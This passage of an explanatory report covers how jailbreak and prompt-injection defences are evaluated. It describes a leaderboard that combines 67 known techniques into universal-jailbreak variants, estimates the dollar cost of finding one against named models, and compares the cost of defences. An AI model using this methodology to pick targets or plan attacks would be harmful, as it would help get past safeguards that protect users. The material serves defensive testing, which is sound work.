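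On two sets of agent tasks, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than spreading runs evenly across tasks. On JailbreakBench it gave little advantage, because GPT-4o mini behaved the same way on nearly all of the 100 harmful requests. The same would happen with a defence that stops almost everything, or a baseline that stops almost nothing. The method should save more runs where attacks succeed only some of the time. It reduces the number of repeats but not the number of tasks. Because it runs borderline requests more often than others, an average ASR has to be calculated by finding the rate for each request and then averaging those rates.

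### What it costs to find a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues' *AI Security Leaderboard*, prepared in July 2026 at FAR.AI, combines these ideas in a large test and puts a price on the attacker's work. It compares complete closed services rather than testing an added defence. The testers look for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on at least 75% of the harmful requests across a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

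The team combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 attack variants. A program chose 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced attacker designed the other 500. The harmful requests numbered 360, with 72 in each of five domains. Trying everything on four models would have taken 2.16 million conversations, so the team used three stages:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Success rate needed to continue |
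|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75%, to count as universal |

The opening stage took 240,000 conversations, a ninth of the full number. It rarely discards a good attack. A variant that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight, while one that works on 25% has an 11% chance. The last stage includes the 32 requests that helped select the surviving variants, so their final success rates are probably slightly too high.

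| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain |

The counts are probably too low, because the judge missed about a quarter of real successes when the team validated it. If it missed the same share here, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured 75%. Results on the weaker models also differed by domain, since random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

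#### How the estimate works

The estimate imagines an attacker who takes variants in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops it unless at least half succeed. The attacker tests the survivors on 103 requests in total, enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably, and stops at the first variant that passes. The expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N × D

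Here c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of variants that pass the eight-request screen, N is the average number of variants the attacker must try to find a universal one, and D corrects for near-duplicates. The correction is needed because sixty versions of one trick are a single weakness, and an attacker is less likely to find that by chance than to find any one of sixty separate weaknesses.

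Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, a tenth of variants pass the screen, one in 50 is universal and D is 2. Each variant then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the total is $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $35. An attacker who skipped the screen would pay $206. In the team's results for cyberattacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the screen reduced the estimated cost from about $6,200 to $581.

The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, but the dollar amounts changed a lot, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and collection of techniques, and they count only random search. Of the expert's variants, 77% were universal on Grok 4.5, so someone with that skill would need to try only one or two.

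#### Why the lower bounds do not prove safety

When no variant is universal, N would be infinite, so the team instead uses the same rule as for 300 attacks without a success. If none of 1,000 random variants works, the true share could still be about 3 in 1,000, and the attacker would then expect to try about 333 variants. The $14,200 is the cost of those attempts.

That figure describes random combinations of these 67 techniques and does not cover the cost of an attack using a different one. It is also an average, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If 3 in 1,000 variants worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100. The published bound is $14,200 for every model and domain without a success, with or without the screen, so it reflects the size of the search more than anything measured on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

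The test's most important gap is that it leaves out adaptive attacks, which learn from the target's responses. Timm and colleagues excluded them because running one for every combination would cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, so the omission matters most for the two models that passed. FAR.AI presents the test as a minimum standard, and it works well as one because any service that fails is easy to attack. Services that pass still need an adaptive test.

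A tester could make the same estimate of the cost of finding a jailbreak with and without the defence. If the defence raised that cost from $58 to $278, the attack would be nearly five times as expensive but still affordable for almost anyone. A tester with a limited budget could also copy the stages and spend the money saved on an adaptive attack against whatever survives.

### What the defence adds to each request

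The running cost of a defence depends mainly on whether it makes the model write more. At Sonnet 5's prices, a call with 3,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens costs 1.4 cents. The additions below are hypothetical, priced at real rates.

| Defence | What it adds | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 200 input tokens | 3% |
| Short instruction that makes the model reason longer | 200 input and 1,000 output tokens | 74% |
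| Review by Mistral Small 4 | Another model reads 3,800 tokens and writes 50 | 4% |
| Review by Sonnet 5 | The same reading and writing at a higher price | 58% |
| Vote among five answers | Four more full calls | 400% |

Published defences vary just as much in cost. The two versions of Anthropic's filters added 23.7% and 3.5% to the computation, while MELON should roughly double it because it runs the agent twice. A defence can also raise the bill by preventing caching. The caching discount applies only to text that is identical from the start of the prompt, so a defence that begins each prompt with a new random marker loses the discount on everything after it.

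The tester should measure a defence's added cost on harmless tasks. A refusal may take 50 tokens where a full answer takes 800, so a defence that causes more refusals will seem to save money if it is tested only on attacks. Dividing the total cost by the number of completed tasks also accounts for any loss of usefulness. Progent cut the share of messaging tasks that an agent completed by more than half, so the cost per completed task would have more than doubled even if each run had cost the same.

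Small overheads are hard to measure because a few long responses can shift the average. Moon compared Sonnet 5 with reasoning effort explicitly set to high and with the setting omitted. Anthropic's documentation gives high as the default, so the two should have cost the same. The explicit setting cost 15% more on average, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. But the median costs were almost equal (4.2 and 4.1 cents), so the gap came mainly from the most expensive calls. The explicit version also always went first in the queue. A tester who saw a defence add 15% in such a test could not be sure that the defence was responsible.

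#### Plotting the three measures together

A scatter plot can show security, usefulness and price at once. The horizontal axis is the false refusal rate, the vertical axis is the ASR, and each defence is a dot with its added cost written beside it. The undefended model is a dot too, with a line from it to each defence, so that the reader can see the baseline. These invented results use the costs from the last table:

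| Defence | ASR | False refusal rate | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 2% | 0% |
| Short instruction | 25% | 3% | 3% |
| Review by Mistral Small 4 | 22% | 9% | 4% |
| Review by Sonnet 5 | 12% | 5% | 58% |
| Vote among five answers | 26% | 4% | 400% |

The vote is worse than the short instruction on all three measures, so these figures give no reason to choose it. The other defences involve a trade-off. Review by Sonnet 5 stops the most attacks but costs 58% more, which may be worth paying if the agent can move money. The short instruction is probably enough for a service that answers questions about opening hours.

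Each dot needs error bars in both directions. With 200 tasks, an ASR of 25% has a margin of about 6 points either way, so the 3-point advantage of the Mistral review over the instruction may be due to chance. The review's extra refusals are easier to establish with a large set of harmless requests. The tester should draw a separate plot for each model and each type of attacker, using the same axes, because a single plot of averages would hide the differences.
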